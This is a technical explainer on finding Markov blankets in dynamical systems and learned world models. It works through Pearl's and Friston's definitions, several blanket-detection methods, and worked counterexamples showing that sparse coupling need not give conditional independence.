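# Finding Markov blankets in dynamical systems and in the latent states of learned world models

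## What is a Markov blanket in a system that changes over time?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a thing from its outside. Once the blanket's values are known, the outside adds no information about the inside, and vice versa. The standard example is a cell. The surrounding fluid affects the interior only through the membrane, so given a complete enough description of the membrane, the fluid adds no information about the interior.

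The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for networks of probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to define what a thing is. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), he argues that for something to exist, it must have internal states that a blanket separates from everything else. Given a record of a system in motion, an algorithm could use this definition to look for blankets and report them as objects, without anyone having marked the objects beforehand. Beck and Ramstead built such an algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) and tested it on systems including a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell. Neural networks that have learned to predict how an environment will change are an appealing next place to look for blankets, but finding them there is harder.

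### Pearl's definition

Pearl worked with directed graphs, in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs from one node to another when the first directly affects the second. An example in UMass lecture slides has five nodes: earthquake, burglary, alarm, neighbor and radio. In the usual version, an earthquake or a burglary can set off the alarm, an earthquake also leads to a radio report, and the alarm leads the neighbor to call.

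The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children, and the other parents of its children. Earthquake has no parents. Its children are alarm and radio, and alarm has one other parent, burglary. So the blanket of earthquake is alarm, radio and burglary. The neighbor's call is not in the blanket, because once we know whether the alarm rang, the call gives us no more information about whether there was an earthquake.

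Burglary belongs to the earthquake's Markov blanket even though burglaries and earthquakes are independent. Suppose each happens on one night in a hundred, and the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens. On a night when the alarm rings, the probability of an earthquake is just over a half. If we also learn that there was a burglary, that probability drops back to one in a hundred. The blanket needs burglary as well as the alarm because knowing a shared effect makes its causes dependent. Statisticians call a shared effect like the alarm a collider.

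In a physical system, a variable on an object's border can fail to be a Markov blanket because it is a collider. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated chemical spots that grow, divide and die, and used the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge as the candidate blanket. Conditioning on that flow raised the statistical dependence between the spot's interior and its surroundings by about 73%. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides of the edge, which makes it a collider like the alarm.

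The definition carries over from one node to a group. Write z for the variables inside, b for the blanket and s for everything else. Then b is a blanket for z when

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

or in words, when, with b fixed, the joint probability of inside and outside is the product of the two separate ones.

A Markov blanket need not be small. The earthquake's blanket is still a blanket if we add the neighbor to it, and all the other variables together always form one, as *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023) notes. The useful kind is a blanket from which no variable can be removed without breaking the independence, strictly called a Markov boundary. There may be more than one. For example, if two thermometers always show the same reading, a boundary can include either of them. Beck and Ramstead use both "blanket" and "boundary"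 for the minimal set, which is harmless as long as the reader knows it.

### Adding time

Pearl's graphs can't directly represent the feedback found in most physical systems, because their arrows never form a cycle. For example, the inside of a cell affects the membrane, and the membrane affects the inside. The standard solution is to make a separate copy of each variable for every time step and draw arrows only from one step to the next.

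Suppose the next value of each element in a row depends on the element's present value and those of its two nearest neighbors. Under Pearl's definition, the Markov blanket of one element at one moment consists of its three parents one step earlier, its three children one step later and its co-parents, which are the two nearest elements on each side at the same moment. Beck and Ramstead use this example to point out that every element has such a blanket at every moment purely because of how the row is wired, so having a blanket cannot be what makes something an object. Much of the literature therefore adds the requirement that each variable stay inside the object, on its blanket or outside it for as long as the object lasts.

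With that requirement in place, the dynamics take a simple form. Each letter now stands for a whole group of changing quantities, which the literature calls external states (s), blanket states (b) and internal states (z):

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + ω_s

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + ω_b

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + ω_z

The left-hand sides are rates of change, the functions f give the predictable part of each rate, and the terms ω are random noise. The important feature is that z does not appear in the first line and s does not appear in the last. The blanket's rate of change may depend on all three variables. It is equally important that the noise terms are independent of one another, because shared random shocks would make the inside and outside move together even with no coupling between them.

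A house is an everyday example, with the outside air as s, the wall as b and the air in the room as z. The table uses invented numbers to show how strongly the rate of change of each temperature (rows) depends on each temperature (columns).

| Rate of change of | Outside air (s) | Wall (b) | Room air (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air (s) | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Wall (b) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Room air (z) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

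This kind of table is called a Jacobian. The 2 in the bottom row means that if the wall is one degree warmer, the room warms two degrees an hour faster. The two zeros mean that outside air and room air have no direct effect on each other, a pattern called sparse coupling. Opening a window would make both entries nonzero. In a nonlinear system the entries change with the state of the system, so the zeros have to hold in every state. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the Jacobian describes effects on the next value instead of on the rate of change. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, writes out the linear version that Beck and Ramstead's algorithm uses, in which one matrix maps the state at each step to the state at the next, with blocks of zeros in the entries that would couple s and z directly.

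Friston's work usually splits the blanket further, into sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* (Parr, Da Costa and Friston, 2019) treats a bacterium's cell surface as sensory and the actin filaments beneath it, which move the cell, as active. Dividing all the variables into "particles", each made of internal states and their blanket, plus whatever lies outside them, gives a "particular partition" (a pun on "particle"). These definitions concern only which states directly influence which, so a state can be sensory without perceiving anything. If we model the wall of the house as two layers, for example, the outer face meets the definition of a sensory state and the inner face meets that of an active state.

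Friston's larger theory, the free energy principle (FEP), uses the blanket to describe perception. If internal and external states are independent given the blanket, then each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states, and these can be paired. Parr and colleagues give the example of vision. A pattern on the retina together with an angle of the eye goes with a most probable location for the object and a most probable pattern of activity in visual cortex, so someone who knew the cortical activity could read off the object's most probable location. The theory then describes the motion of the internal states as lowering variational free energy, which statisticians minimize when they do approximate inference. Under this description, the internal states behave *as if* they were inferring the causes of the sensory states. This requires the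 pairing to be well defined, which is an extra condition. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents the FEP as a general description of things defined in a certain way, not as a falsifiable theory of how things behave. An algorithm can look for blankets without using any of this theory. Beck and Ramstead caution that a blanket shows only that a system *can* be divided into two interacting parts.

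### Three claims under one name

When a paper reports a Markov blanket in a dynamical system, it may be asserting any of three things.

The term "Markov blanket" may refer to sparse coupling, which is a property of the system's equations. Anyone who has the Jacobian can check for it by looking for zeros, without using probabilities.

The blanket condition may mean that inside and outside are independent, given the blanket, at the same moment. This is called steady-state independence because the probabilities come from the system's long-run distribution, once its statistics have stopped changing. For the house, we could measure the temperatures at random moments over many years and keep only the measurements taken when the wall was at 15 degrees. If the room's temperature still carries any information about the temperature outside among those measurements, the wall's temperature is not a blanket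 in this sense. Pearson tested the chemical spots this way, and lists the restriction to a single instant as a limitation because a blanket may more naturally concern a history.

Path independence is a condition on whole histories. Suppose we have a complete recording of the wall's temperature for, say, a week, along with the temperatures at the start. Path independence holds if the room's record for that week then adds no information about the weather's record. Recent work on the FEP has moved toward this version. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) defines a particle's blanket by paths without assuming that the system ever settles down, which suits things like flames that burn and go out. Beck and Ramstead take the same approach.

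Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. For instance, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) found that a missing coupling guarantees same-moment independence only in certain cases.

### An older search for blankets

Machine learning has had algorithms for finding Markov blankets in data for decades, but their purpose is feature selection, which is a different task from finding blankets in a system that changes over time. In feature selection, a researcher has a table with, say, a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, picks one column to predict, and wants to know which of the others to keep. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019) credits Koller and Sahami with bringing Markov boundaries to this problem in 1996. The boundary of the chosen column contains all the information the table has about it, so in theory it is the best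 set of predictors. A researcher interested in the activation of a single gene can therefore look for that gene's boundary without working out the network for all the others.

In that problem the inside is known from the start, because it is the chosen column, and only the blanket has to be found. Someone searching for objects must also find how many there are and which variables form the inside of each. The labels depend on each other, because moving one variable from inside to outside changes what the blanket has to contain. With 20 elements and three labels there are about 3.5 billion ways to assign them, even if the labels stay fixed over time. The rows of the usual table also have no time order. Shuffling the patients changes nothing, whereas shuffling the frames of a film of a burning fuse destroys what one wanted to find.

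### World models and their latent states

A world model is a trained network that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. A robot can use one to predict what different actions would do before it carries any of them out.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, study models of this kind on some very simple tasks. In one of them, CartPole, a cart has to move so as to swing a pole upright. The simulator describes the whole situation with five numbers. The network may get only images, in some cases 64 pixels by 64, and no single image shows how fast the pole is swinging. It has to piece together from past images and actions whatever it needs for prediction, and it stores the result in a latent state: an internal vector, or in some designs a set of vectors, that encodes the current situation. Calling the latent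 state h, to keep it apart from the internal states z, the model has two parts:

h(t) = encoder(observations up to t, actions before t)

predicted h(t + 1) = predictor(h(t), action at t)

Apart from the action, the second line is an ordinary dynamical system. It has a state and a rule for the next state, so it has a Jacobian that we can search for blocks of zeros. But we might not learn anything about the cart and the pole from a blanket found there. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared the predicted latent states with those the encoder later produced from real observations. None of the three model families they tested tracked the environment's dynamics faithfully across the tasks, even though some models earned high rewards.

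A more basic difficulty is that every definition above assumes a list of variables to divide, and for a latent state it is not clear what should be on that list. In a simulation of a Newton's cradle, someone has decided in advance what the balls are, so the algorithm receives measurements for each ball and only has to sort the balls into inside, boundary and outside. A latent vector is a list of numbers that need not correspond to separate objects. In a model of a cart and pole, one number might track the pole's angle, a blend of that angle and the cart's speed, or something physicists have no name for. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that one can change the coordinates of a latent space without changing the model's predictions, provided that everything reading from it changes to match. The predictions therefore give no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

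## How are blankets found from the couplings between variables?

Once the variables are defined, the simplest way to look for blankets is to tabulate which variables directly influence which, then search the table for groups that the rest of the system influences only through a set of border variables. Friston's searches of 2013, 2019 and 2021 all work this way. Two newer proposals start with unlabeled recordings or with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and have to infer the influences from these.

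### A blanket in a simulated soup

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 small subsystems, which he compares to large molecules, moving around on a plane. Each has a position, a velocity, and three "electrochemical" states that follow the Lorenz equations, a well-known chaotic system. Subsystems less than one unit apart influence each other's electrochemical states. They also repel each other strongly at very short range, and attract each other more weakly if their electrochemical states agree. A pull toward the center keeps the soup together. Friston picked a third of the subsystems at random, which he calls closed, and stopped them from influencing the electrochemical states of others.

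He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds. With most settings it settles after about 1,000 seconds into a restless clump. He then took the last 256 seconds and recorded the contacts in a matrix A, with a nonzero entry in row i, column j if subsystem j was in a position to influence subsystem i at least once. From A he computed a second matrix:

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The three terms correspond to the children, the parents, and the children's other parents in Pearl's definition of a blanket. The list χ has a 1 for each subsystem in a group and a 0 for every other subsystem. The group's blanket consists of the subsystems outside the group that have nonzero entries in the product Bχ.

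This gives the blanket of any group we choose, but we still need a way to choose the group. Friston used the principal eigenvector of B, which gives every subsystem a score. A subsystem scores high if B links it to many others that also score high. He took the eight highest-scoring subsystems as the internal ones and computed their blanket as B·χ. Blanket members that external subsystems influence are sensory, and the others are active.

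The eight internal subsystems formed a small loop with a short tail. Since 82 subsystems were outside, the blanket must have had 38, nearly five times as many as the inside. The active subsystems lay beneath the sensory ones, which Friston compares to a cell's skeleton holding up its surface.

Much of the picture's resemblance to a cell follows from the method. Only near neighbors can influence each other, so the most interconnected group must be compact, and whatever lies next to it goes into the blanket. Friston calls it unsurprising that the internal subsystems are close together. He finds it more remarkable that the closed subsystems all ended up at the edge of the soup, and that no simulation produced a closed internal one. The scoring probably contributes to the absence of closed internal subsystems, since a closed subsystem influences no others, has few links in B and so gets a low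 score.

The blanket also depends on the time window. A single contact is enough for an entry in A, so a longer window can add influences but never remove any. If Friston had used a window long enough for every subsystem to come into contact with every other, none would have counted as external.

### The same rule on a chain of five

A small example shows what the rule does. Take five variables in a row, 1–2–3–4–5, each of which influences its immediate neighbors. B is then:

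| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose variable 1 is the inside. Then χ is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and Bχ is the first column of B, which has nonzero entries in rows 1, 2 and 3. Variable 1 is the inside, so the blanket is {2, 3} and the outside is {4, 5}.

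Variable 1 has no direct contact with variable 3, so sparse coupling requires only variable 2 in the blanket. Variable 3 is also included because it is a co-parent with 1. Both influence 2, which makes 2 a collider like the burglar alarm. If each new value of 2 is the sum of the last values of 1 and 3, plus a little noise, then when 2 has just become 10 and we learn that 3 was at 4, we can infer that 1 was at about 6. A recording of variable 2 alone therefore makes 1 and 3 informative about each other. Adding 3 to the blanket solves this problem, and it creates no similar link between 1 and the outside because the new values of 3 depend on 2 and 4 but not on 1.

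The larger blanket, {2, 3}, also divides into sensory and active states. Variable 3 is sensory because the inside doesn't influence it, and variable 2 is active because the outside doesn't influence it. If 2 were the whole blanket, it would be neither, because both the inside and the outside would influence it. The zeros alone don't determine whether {2, 3} also makes 1 independent of {4, 5} at a single moment.

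Friston's way of choosing the internal variables leaves no external ones in this chain. The principal eigenvector gives the highest score to variable 3, in the middle, so if we ask for one internal variable, we get 3. The third column of B has no zeros, so the blanket is {1, 2, 4, 5}, which is every other variable. The soup was large and sparse enough to avoid this, but it can happen in a small or densely connected system.

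### What the tests on the soup measured

Friston tested whether the internal subsystems carried information about the external ones. He reduced the internal electrochemical activity over the last 512 seconds to 32 patterns, allowing for delays of up to 16 seconds in either direction. He then used a linear fit to predict the movement of each of the 82 external subsystems from these patterns. For comparison, he reversed the external movements in time, which destroys any link with the internal activity but leaves the movements as smooth or jerky as before.

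Five of the 82 real fits were better than the best reversed fit, and Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. The subsystem he could predict best was farthest from the inside.

The probability of 0.00052 is a little too low because it is for six or more subsystems beating the threshold by luck, rather than five or more. If each of the 82 external subsystems has one chance in 82, the probability for five or more is about 0.0034. The external subsystems also affect each other, so they are not independent trials. Some link between inside and outside is still to be expected, because they affect each other through the blanket.

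The bigger problem is that Friston did not hold the blanket's states fixed, so this does not test the blanket. He found that internal and external states are related, which fits the FEP's claim that internal states track external ones. But they could be related in the same way even if the 38 subsystems between them were not a blanket.

Friston also damaged the soup. In separate runs, he closed the active, sensory or internal subsystems, so they could no longer influence the electrochemical states of their neighbors, and followed each run for another 512 seconds. The arrangement held in the undamaged soup. When he closed the active subsystems, they soon ended up outside the clump, and sensory subsystems moved in among the internal ones. Closed sensory subsystems drifted away, and closed internal subsystems migrated out through their own blanket. He takes this as evidence that the object maintains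 itself.

Friston compared the damaged soups only with the intact one. If this were a biological experiment, I would want a control with the same damage to randomly chosen subsystems. In the original run, closed subsystems ended up at the edge, so closing almost any group might drive it outward, whether or not it belonged to a blanket.

### Dividing the whole system, at several scales

The 2013 procedure identifies one object and treats everything else as external. But Friston notes in the same paper that a system can have many blankets. An animal's blanket, for example, encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose the blankets of their cells. His 2019 monograph, *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, therefore gives a procedure for dividing all the variables into particles and then grouping the particles into larger ones. *Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and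 colleagues, 2021) applies this procedure to a brain scan.

1. Estimate the Jacobian. In a simulation we can calculate it from the equations. For the brain, Friston and colleagues fitted a linear model in which the rate of change of each region's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of all regions, plus noise. The weights are the entries of the Jacobian. The model also allows for the delay between neural activity and the blood signal that the scanner measures.
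2. Prune it. Fitted weights are almost never exactly zero, so someone has to decide which ones to treat as zero. Friston and colleagues removed the connections between two regions, in both directions at once, if the evidence favored the model without them by about 20 to 1. They also excluded connections longer than 32 mm from the start, treating matching places in the two hemispheres as neighbors.
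3. Pick the state with the densest connections to others and make it internal. The user decides how many internal states each particle gets.
4. Find its blanket with the matrix B. The internal state and its blanket are now a particle.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the states that remain, until every state belongs to a particle. Near the end, all the leftover states usually border on existing particles, so they become particles with no inside.
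6. Discard the internal states, and replace each particle's blanket with a few slow eigenmodes.
7. Treat these eigenmodes as the new states and go back to step 3.

An eigenmode is a pattern across several variables that grows or decays at a single rate. If two rooms are joined by an open door, any difference between their temperatures vanishes within minutes, while their average temperature may take hours to approach the temperature outdoors. Keeping only the slow mode means keeping the average and treating the difference as noise. The internal states can be dropped because, by definition, they affect other particles only through the blanket.

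In a worked example in Friston's monograph, the procedure grouped 896 variables from a version of the soup into 128 particles, which he identifies with the molecules. It found 18 particles at the next scale up and two at the scale above that. Friston set the number of internal states per particle to one, four and one at the three scales. He suggests regarding the 18 particles as cells, but only five of them have any internal states. The other 13 consist only of blanket states, which is awkward for a theory in which a thing must have internal states to exist.

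### The brain scan

The brain data came from one person, who watched moving dots during 360 scans taken about three seconds apart. Friston and colleagues first merged neighboring points of the scan into 1,024 small regions with one activity level each. The Jacobian therefore had over a million entries, which took about 45 minutes to estimate. Pruning removed nearly 60% of the estimated connections.

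The procedure then grouped the 1,024 regions into 57 particles, the 57 into five, and the five into one. The first of the 57 covers the visual cortex and consists of one internal state, 29 active states and 44 sensory states. The 57 particles are about the size of the areas that anatomists distinguish by their cells, and the five correspond roughly to the lobes of the brain. Activity in the original regions typically fades in about a second, compared with about ten seconds in the final particle.

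The method itself accounts for at least part of these results. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the slowing is guaranteed, because every round discards the fast modes. The ban on long connections helps to make the particles compact, and treating matching places in the two hemispheres as neighbors helps to make them symmetric. The data do give some support for short connections, since the model that allowed connections only up to about 18 mm had the most evidence of those compared. But the procedure always puts every state in some particle, so it cannot return the result that a system contains no objects.

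Friston and colleagues had meant the method as a tool for simplifying brain scans before other analyses, but its foundations and the question of uniqueness "proved too involved to support a simple and practical procedure", so they offer the brain scan as a case study instead. They write that any coupled system has a vast number of particular partitions, and that starting from different internal states, or a different number of them, would give another one. They call their rule of starting with the most connected state sensible but somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that their partition is specific to the person scanned and the task performed.

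Someone has to set several numbers in the software by hand. An earlier version of the program for brain scans, *spm_mb_ui.m* (Friston, 2019), uses 512 regions and a limit of 48 mm, while the published analysis uses 1,024 regions and 32 mm. The routine that selects the slow modes, *spm_A_reduce.m* (Friston), has a default cutoff of 8 for the rate of decay, which the brain program replaces with 1. Both programs keep at most eight modes per particle.

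In a nonlinear system, two variables may influence each other at one moment and not at the next. Friston and colleagues therefore say that an entry in the Jacobian should stay at zero for a suitably long time before it counts as a missing connection. The researcher must choose how long, and for the soup this was the 256-second window.

*Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (2021) instead looks for zeros in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the logarithm of the system's long-run probabilities. These zeros directly indicate statistical independence, whereas zeros in the Jacobian indicate a lack of influence. The sensory states are the smallest set that the Hessian links to the combined internal and active states. Together with the active states, they form the blanket.

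### Searching raw recordings

All these methods need a matrix of influences. Gunnar Zarncke, founder of the German alignment nonprofit aintelope, is trying to do without one. In his project, Unsupervised Agent Discovery, he aims to find agents in a complex system without assuming them in advance. The Foresight Institute's profile *Gunnar Zarncke* mentions tools for regulators as one possible use.

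Zarncke's program takes unlabeled columns of numbers. It drops the columns that hardly ever change and clusters the rest by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It then tests whether each cluster's next values are independent of the next values of everything else, given the cluster's present values. The test allows a small amount of leftover information, ε, because real boundaries leak some information. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters. Once the clusters pass, it labels the variables in each as sensory, active or internal.

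Zarncke tested the program on his own simulation, in which several simple controllers share an environment. He gives no accuracy figures but describes the program's errors. It quickly merges agents that interact or share resources into one. It also merges agents that all do the same thing, such as solar panels in different places that respond identically to the sun, and the blanket test confirms this grouping. Unless the recording is long, the program mislabels variables that rarely change, so Zarncke rewrote his simulated agents to avoid such variables.

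The solar panels illustrate a general weakness. If two things each have a blanket, the two blankets together form a blanket for the pair. A test for blankets can therefore reject a cluster that cuts through an object, but it can't tell one object from two. Zarncke's program makes this worse by merging clusters whenever the test fails. In the extreme case, only one cluster is left, and it passes automatically because there is nothing outside it to be independent of.

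The program is also slow, because the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of variables. If the recording leaves out a common cause of two agents, the program may put their boundary in the wrong place. Zarncke does not yet consider the program a working method for real-world data.

### Choosing the scale first

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes a way to calculate which scale to use. The method starts from a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of going from each state of the whole system to each possible next state.

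The method relies on the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's concept of effective information. Suppose we put a system into a state chosen at random, with all states equally likely. Effective information is how much knowing this state reduces our uncertainty about the next one. It can go up when we describe the system more coarsely. Take a system with four states. Each of the first three moves at random to one of those three, and the fourth always stays where it is. The effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we lump the first three states together, we no longer describe the unpredictable moves among them. This leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and effective information rises to 1 bit.

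The draft's procedure computes the effective information for many ways of lumping states together and keeps the one that scores highest. It then finds a network of parts exchanging messages that reproduces the transition probabilities at that scale, with a penalty for complicated networks. Finally, it looks for clusters in the network with strong connections inside and weak ones to the rest. These clusters are supposed to be the agents, with Markov blankets as their boundaries.

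The draft's central claim is that, in systems shaped by selection, blankets form at the scale with the most effective information. This is supposed to follow because selection favors systems that determine much of their own future, and such systems need strong internal connections and weak connections to their surroundings. The draft contains no proof and no test on a simulated or real system. In its diagram, effective information rises from 0.8 to 2.1 bits as the scale gets coarser, but these numbers are illustrative.

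I'm using two coins to show a gap in the reasoning that more work would have to close.

 

Lumping groups the *states* of the whole system, whereas finding a blanket means grouping its *variables*, so a lumping need not reveal a blanket. For example, two coins have four joint states, which we can lump into "the coins match" and "the coins differ". This is a valid coarse description, but it doesn't put one coin inside a boundary and the other outside. A cluster in the fourth step may also have no exact blanket, because its connections to other clusters may be weak rather than absent.

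The calculation would also be enormous. Twenty on-off variables have about a million joint states, so the table of transition probabilities would have about a trillion entries. Even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so in practice someone would have to decide which groupings to try.

### What the user has to choose

Each method leaves some decisions to the person running it.

| Method | Starting point | What the user sets |
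|---|---|---|
| Friston, soup of 2013 | Record of contacts | Length of the time window (256 s); number of internal subsystems (8) |
| Friston, soup of 2019 | Jacobian from the simulation | Period over which to average the Jacobian (64 time steps); internal states per particle at each scale (1, 4, 1); cutoff for slow modes |
| Friston and colleagues, brain scan | Jacobian estimated from data | Number of starting regions (1,024); longest connection (32 mm); evidence needed for pruning (20 to 1); internal states per particle (1); cutoff for slow modes |
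| Unsupervised Agent Discovery | Unlabeled recordings | Length of recording; how much a variable must change to count; starting number of clusters; tolerated leak (ε) |
| Causal-emergence draft | Transition probabilities | Groupings of states to try; penalty for complicated networks; how separate a cluster must be |

Friston and colleagues find the cutoff for slow modes fairly easy to defend, because there is a clear reason to ignore patterns that vanish quickly. They see a more serious problem in choosing the number of internal states and how to pick them. That choice largely determines which objects are found, and the definition of a blanket gives no guidance on how to make it.

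They suggest two ways to deal with this. One is to generate many partitions and look for properties they all share. The other is to define what makes one partition the best, though they are unsure that a best one exists. Friston had already made a proposal of the second kind in 2013, when he conjectured that the blankets of living things are those whose states vary least, as measured by entropy. He did not use this criterion to choose the blanket in his soup, and he pointed out that a stone has low entropy too. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm instead chooses the labels under which a model best accounts for the recording.

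## Does sparse coupling make the inside independent of the outside?

Sparse coupling, meaning zeros in a table of influences, is not enough to make the inside independent of the outside. Independence requires further conditions, which depend on whether we hold fixed the blanket's present value or its whole history. Two examples small enough to check by hand show each kind of independence failing despite the zeros.

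### Fixing the blanket at one moment

Take three variables in a one-way chain. The outside s drives the blanket b, b drives the inside z, and nothing flows back. Each variable also decays toward zero at rate 1 and receives its own noise:

ds/dt = −s + ω_s

db/dt = s − b + ω_b

dz/dt = b − z + ω_z

The Jacobian J has rows (−1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and both entries that would link s and z are zero. Let the noise covariance be 2I, so the three noises are independent and equally strong.

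In a linear system like this, the long-run distribution is Gaussian, so the covariances contain everything there is to know about dependence. Call the table of covariances Σ. Once the statistics have stopped changing, the effect of the couplings on Σ must balance the effect of the noise:

JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2I = 0

This is the Lyapunov equation. Here we can solve it one entry at a time, because each line needs only the lines before it:

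- var(s) = 1
- cov(s, b) = var(s)/2 = 1/2
- cov(s, z) = cov(s, b)/2 = 1/4
- var(b) = 1 + cov(s, b) = 3/2
- cov(b, z) = [cov(s, z) + var(b)]/2 = 7/8
- var(z) = 1 + cov(b, z) = 15/8

For Gaussian variables, the covariance that remains between s and z once we know b is

cov(s, z | b) = cov(s, z) − cov(s, b) cov(b, z)/var(b) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24

Since this isn't zero, b is not a blanket in the steady-state sense. As a correlation, it comes to about −0.04.

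The minus sign makes sense if we think of s as the weather, b as a wall and z as the air in a room. Suppose the wall is at its usual temperature but the room is unusually warm. Since the wall heats the room, the wall was probably warmer a while ago and has since cooled, which suggests that it is cold outside. The room's temperature gives information about the wall's past that the wall's present temperature does not.

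The correlation is so small that it would take about 2,600 independent observations for it to be two standard errors from zero. A test on a short recording would therefore probably miss the correlation and classify the wall as a blanket.

A zero in J does carry over to the inverse covariance matrix if influence runs equally in both directions. For a symmetric J and equal noise, the Lyapunov equation gives Σ = −J⁻¹, so the inverse of Σ is −J. A zero in the inverse covariance matrix of Gaussian variables means that two of them are independent given all the others, so each zero in J implies such an independence. For example, if the rows of J are changed to (−1, ½, 0), (½, −1, ½) and (0, ½, −1), with the same noise, then cov(s, z) = 1/2, cov(s, b) = cov(b, z) = 1 and var(b) = 2. The covariance of s and z given b is therefore 1/2 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0.

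The symmetric chain is at equilibrium in the physicist's sense, meaning that a film of it would look statistically the same played backward. In a film of the one-way chain, the peaks of s tend to come before those of b, so we could tell whether the film was playing forward or backward.

When influence runs both ways but is not symmetric, the inside and outside can still be correlated given the boundary. In the house from the first section, the wall and the room affect each other with different strengths. If all three temperatures receive equal noise, the outdoor and room temperatures have a correlation of about −0.07 given the wall temperature. This correlation would be exactly zero if the noise variance were 50 times as large in the wall as outdoors, and 200 times as large in the room as outdoors. But in a real house, most of the random variation comes from the weather.

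### Fixing the blanket's whole history

In the one-way chain, the dependence disappears once we know the whole history of b. The room's input is then known, and the rest of its variation comes from its own noise and its starting temperature, whose effect fades over time. In the symmetric chain, knowing the middle variable's history can create dependence between the ends, because that variable receives input from both and is therefore a collider, like the burglar alarm.

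To see how much this matters, suppose that s and z take fresh values at every step, independently of each other and each with variance 1, and that the next value of the blanket is

b′ = s + z + noise of variance 1

Then b′ has variance 3 and a covariance of 1 with each of s and z. Given b′, the covariance of s and z is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, and the variance of each falls to 2/3, so their correlation is −0.5. A longer recording of b doesn't remove the dependence, because each new value creates another such link.

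A short derivation gives the general condition. With independent noise and discrete time steps, the probability of one step is a product of three factors:

p(s′, b′, z′ | s, b, z) = p(s′ | s, b) · p(b′ | s, b, z) · p(z′ | b, z)

The probability of a whole history is the product of these steps. If we fix the history of b, the first factor involves only the external history and the last only the internal one. The middle factor involves both, and it is what can tie them together. Now suppose that the blanket consists of sensory states, which don't depend on z, and active states, which don't depend on s:

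p(b′ | s, b, z) = p(sensory′ | s, b) · p(active′ | b, z)

Every factor now belongs to one side or the other, so the inside and outside histories are independent given the blanket's history and the starting values. The condition is that no single blanket variable takes input from both sides, though blanket variables may influence one another freely.

Friston's 2013 rule meets this condition by adding co-parents to the blanket, provided that the table contains every influence, the zeros stay fixed and the noises are independent. The rule then guarantees path independence, but not steady-state independence, as the one-way chain shows.

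The equations behind dynamic Markov blanket detection don't ensure that the condition holds. Beck and Ramstead define blankets by paths, but the linear model in their algorithm has zeros only between s and z. A blanket variable can still take input from both, and one such variable is enough to break path independence. The algorithm may learn a blanket with separate sensory and active parts, but the zeros don't guarantee that it will.

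### Counterexamples in both directions

In 2013, Friston defined the blanket by couplings. Later versions of his argument defined it by steady-state probabilities, and in his 2019 monograph he held that the first definition implies the second. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither definition implies the other.

Their counterexamples are linear systems with four variables: one external, one sensory, one active and one internal. Every variable decays at rate 1. In the first system, every link that the sensory/active split allows has a strength of −2/3, and the forbidden links are absent. The external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables. If we fix one of the couplings in this family of systems and vary another, the correlation vanishes only at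 a few isolated values.

The second system has allowed links of strength −1/2 and weak forbidden links of about −0.08. The forbidden links cancel the dependence that the allowed links create, so the internal and external variables are exactly independent at any one moment. A search based on steady-state statistics would report a blanket, even though the inside and outside affect each other directly through some of the forbidden links.

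The table compares these systems with the ones above. The last row is a symmetric chain that Biehl and colleagues use elsewhere in their critique. It has four variables, in the order external, sensory, active, internal, with couplings of 1/2. The last column follows from extending the derivation above to continuous time.

| System | No direct coupling? | Independent at one moment, given the blanket? | Independent over whole histories? |
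|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | Yes | No (−0.04) | Yes |
| Symmetric chain of three | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biehl and colleagues, first system | Yes | No (0.15) | Yes |
| Biehl and colleagues, second system | No | Yes | No |
| Symmetric chain of four | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply that some of the critique's observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They grant that neither condition implies the other, but answer that the FEP is only about systems that satisfy both, which the early papers had not made explicit. They also warn that the usual rule of parents, children and co-parents can't be applied directly to a dynamical system's couplings to find its steady-state blankets.

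This reply defends the theory by narrowing what it covers. Anyone searching for blankets must then do more work, because finding the zeros is no longer enough to show that the theory applies to what they found.

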